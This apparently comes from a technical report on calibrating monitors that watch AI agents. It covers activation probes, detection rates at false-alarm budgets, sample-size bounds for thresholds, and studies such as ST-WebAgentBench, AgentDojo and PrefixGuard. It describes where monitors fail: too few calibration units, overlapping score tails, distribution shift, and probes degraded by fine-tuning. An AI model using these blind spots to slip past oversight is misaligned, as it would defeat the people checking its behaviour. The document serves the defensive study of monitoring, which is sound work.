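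Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 bad cases for adequate support. The test produced 38, so Gao labelled the support insufficient and did not add or rerun cases. Two more bad cases would hardly have changed the conclusions about false alarms, which are based on the 75 benign cases. But the detection rates remain uncertain, and the test covers only one agent model and one type of attack.

### Where the probes helped

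Probes did better on high-stakes inputs and refusals, where nearly every unit had only one score. The table compares text monitors with monitors that combine text and a probe.

| Setting and monitor | False alarms / caught at 5% budget | False alarms / caught at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, text only | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| High-stakes inputs, text and probe | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
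| Refusals, text only | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
| Refusals, text and probe | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |

The combined monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the 5% budget, adding the probe raised detection by 26 percentage points on high-stakes inputs and 11 on refusals. The gains were smaller at the 10% budget, where the 95% interval for the change on high-stakes inputs was −2 to +22 percentage points.

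The comparison on high-stakes inputs favours the probe, because the text monitor there used only word statistics. For refusals, the text monitor also had forecasts from the larger Qwen model. Some refusal test requests had appeared in the training data, but removing them still left a gain of 8 points at the 5% budget.

Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from the text it reads. An ideal monitor with access to the same text could therefore do at least as well without a probe. The gains show that a probe can extract useful information with little compute, but not that the activations contain information missing from the text.

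Gao required a monitor to catch at least 80% of bad units at both budgets, and neither combined monitor did. The 80% threshold is a choice, and a monitor that catches 64% or 72% could still be useful as a first filter.

Another experiment on refusals shows why AUROC is a poor guide for choosing between monitors. Gao trained a probe to rank well only in the region where false alarms stay below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test data. A similar probe designed for the 5% budget caught only 57% of refusals, down from 72%.

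### How many benign units a threshold needs

A monitor can have thousands of scores and still have too few independent units to set a threshold. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) derive the minimum number of such units for any classifier that produces a score. E-valuator requires the same minimum.

The most cautious finite threshold that n calibration units can supply is the highest of their maxima. It is too low only if all n maxima fall below the value that a share α of benign units exceed. For independent units the chance of this is (1 − α)^n, which the operator wants to be at most δ:

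(1 − α)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α).

For α = 5% and 95% confidence, so that δ is also 5%, the result is 58.4, or 59 benign units after rounding up.

| False-alarm limit per unit | Benign units for 95% confidence | Benign units for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
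| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence the minimum is about 3/α units, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many. Raising the confidence to 99%, which reduces the chance of an unsuitable threshold from 5% to 1%, requires only about 50% more units.

The minimum number of units usually gives a very strict threshold. With 59 benign units, a new unit exceeds the highest maximum only 1.7% of the time on average, so the monitor uses about a third of its 5% budget. Gao had 372 benign units for refusals, enough to set the threshold at the 12th-highest maximum, which a new unit exceeds about 3.2% of the time. More units therefore let the operator lower the threshold and catch more failures.

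### Why 23 units were too few

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether web agents can complete business tasks without breaking rules. One rule requires the agent to ask before deleting a customer record. Gao used tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer relations, and scored the agent before every browser action.

The test produced 2,237 scores from 173 runs, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. But many runs were variants of the same task, and the calibration set contained only 23 independent benign templates. If the threshold is the highest of the 23 templates' maximum scores, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9^23, or 8.9%. The chance that it exceeds 5% is 31%, and both chances are above the 5% allowed. With 23 templates, the lowest limit on the false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed with 95% confidence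 is about 12%.

Gao's rule therefore set the threshold to infinity, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao records this as an abstention, because reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would make an unusable monitor look perfect. The operator would have needed at least six more benign templates for the 10% budget and 36 more for the 5% budget, and scoring more actions in the same runs would not have replaced them.

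### Three different failures

The audit contains three problems that require different remedies: too few benign units, scores that overlap in the tail, and deployment that differs from calibration.

On ST-WebAgentBench, more benign units would have allowed a finite threshold. Whether that threshold would have caught many failures is unknown.

For refusals, there were plenty of benign units, but the highest benign scores overlapped with those of requests the model refused. Gao checked this by dropping the safety margin and setting the threshold nominally at 5%. The probe then caught 75% of refusals instead of 72%, still below the required 80%. A larger calibration set can reduce the margin but can't remove the overlap, so improving detection further would require a better detector or aggregation rule.

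On AgentDojo at the 10% budget, Gao had enough benign cases and the monitors caught more than half of the bad ones. The thresholds failed because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. Adding calibration cases of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. The operator would need to calibrate on benign cases that resemble current use and keep checking the false-alarm rate on new ones.

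Changing the monitored model can also make calibration obsolete. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models and tested the same probes after 12 kinds of model update. Quantisation lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests, compared with 43% for fine-tuning with small added weight matrices and 54% for fine-tuning on top of a quantised model. Probes for private information lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 57% of tests, while probes that distinguish safe from unsafe requests did so in 8%.

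AUROC understated the effect here too. For high-stakes probes, the median loss in AUROC was 0.014, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Most of the signal was still present in a slightly different form. Realigning the activations without new labels repaired all 111 damaged probes that Duan selected for repair. An operator would need to check the alarm threshold on fresh benign episodes afterwards.

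### PrefixGuard: good ranking, late alarms

A monitor may keep false alarms within the set limit and still raise its alarms too late for anyone to act. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) measured this on agents that browse websites, hold conversations, write code and use a command line. Its software converts each step into standard fields, such as the action, the tool and the result. A small recurrent network then updates a risk score after every step.

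The network learns to give a high score only when a run will fail and at most three steps remain. Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10% of successful calibration runs would trigger at least one alarm. They count an alarm as early if it occurs with more than three steps left in a failed run.

| Benchmark | AUPRC | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged at any point | Failed runs flagged early |
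|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 0.90 | 7.9% | 29% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with tools) | 0.70 | 8.9% | 98% | 19% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 0.53 | 10.5% | 95% | 4% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.56 | 10.1% | 97% | 18% |

WebArena had the highest AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve), even though its alarms were the worst. AUPRC averages the share of flagged steps that are close to a failure as the threshold falls. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of such steps in the data, which was 36% on WebArena and 7% to 9% elsewhere. WebArena's share was high because its runs were short, averaging 8.6 steps, and 92% of them failed.

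Huang and colleagues derive how much this difference matters. If 78% of the steps close to a failure look different from other steps and the rest look the same, the best possible AUPRC is 0.90 with WebArena's share of steps close to a failure, but only 0.82 with TerminalBench's. AUPRC scores from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

WebArena also had little data for setting a threshold. Huang and colleagues used a tenth of the training runs for calibration. If their success rate matched the overall rate, only about 28 of them were successful, just below the 29 needed to guarantee a 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence. Loosening the limit to 20% of successful runs raised the share of early alarms only to 0.8%, while the same change on TerminalBench raised it from 18% to 34%.

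Huang and colleagues attribute the late alarms on WebArena to failures that become recognisable only near the end of a run. The training target is another likely cause, because it trains the network to give low scores to the earlier steps of failed runs. In a later version of the study, they also trained monitors to give every step of a failed run a high score. With this target, an average of 40% of a failed WebArena run remained when the alarm came, compared with 3.5% under the original target. Both averages count runs without an alarm as zero, and the false-alarm rate was 9%.

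Some of these early alarms may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than anything the agent did. Every test task appeared in the training data, so the network could learn which tasks usually fail and flag them from the start. The later version also added runs from newer agents, which raised WebArena's overall success rate from 8% to 22%. This implies that the newer agents succeeded about 60% of the time, so recognizing which agent was running could help the network predict failure before anything had gone wrong.
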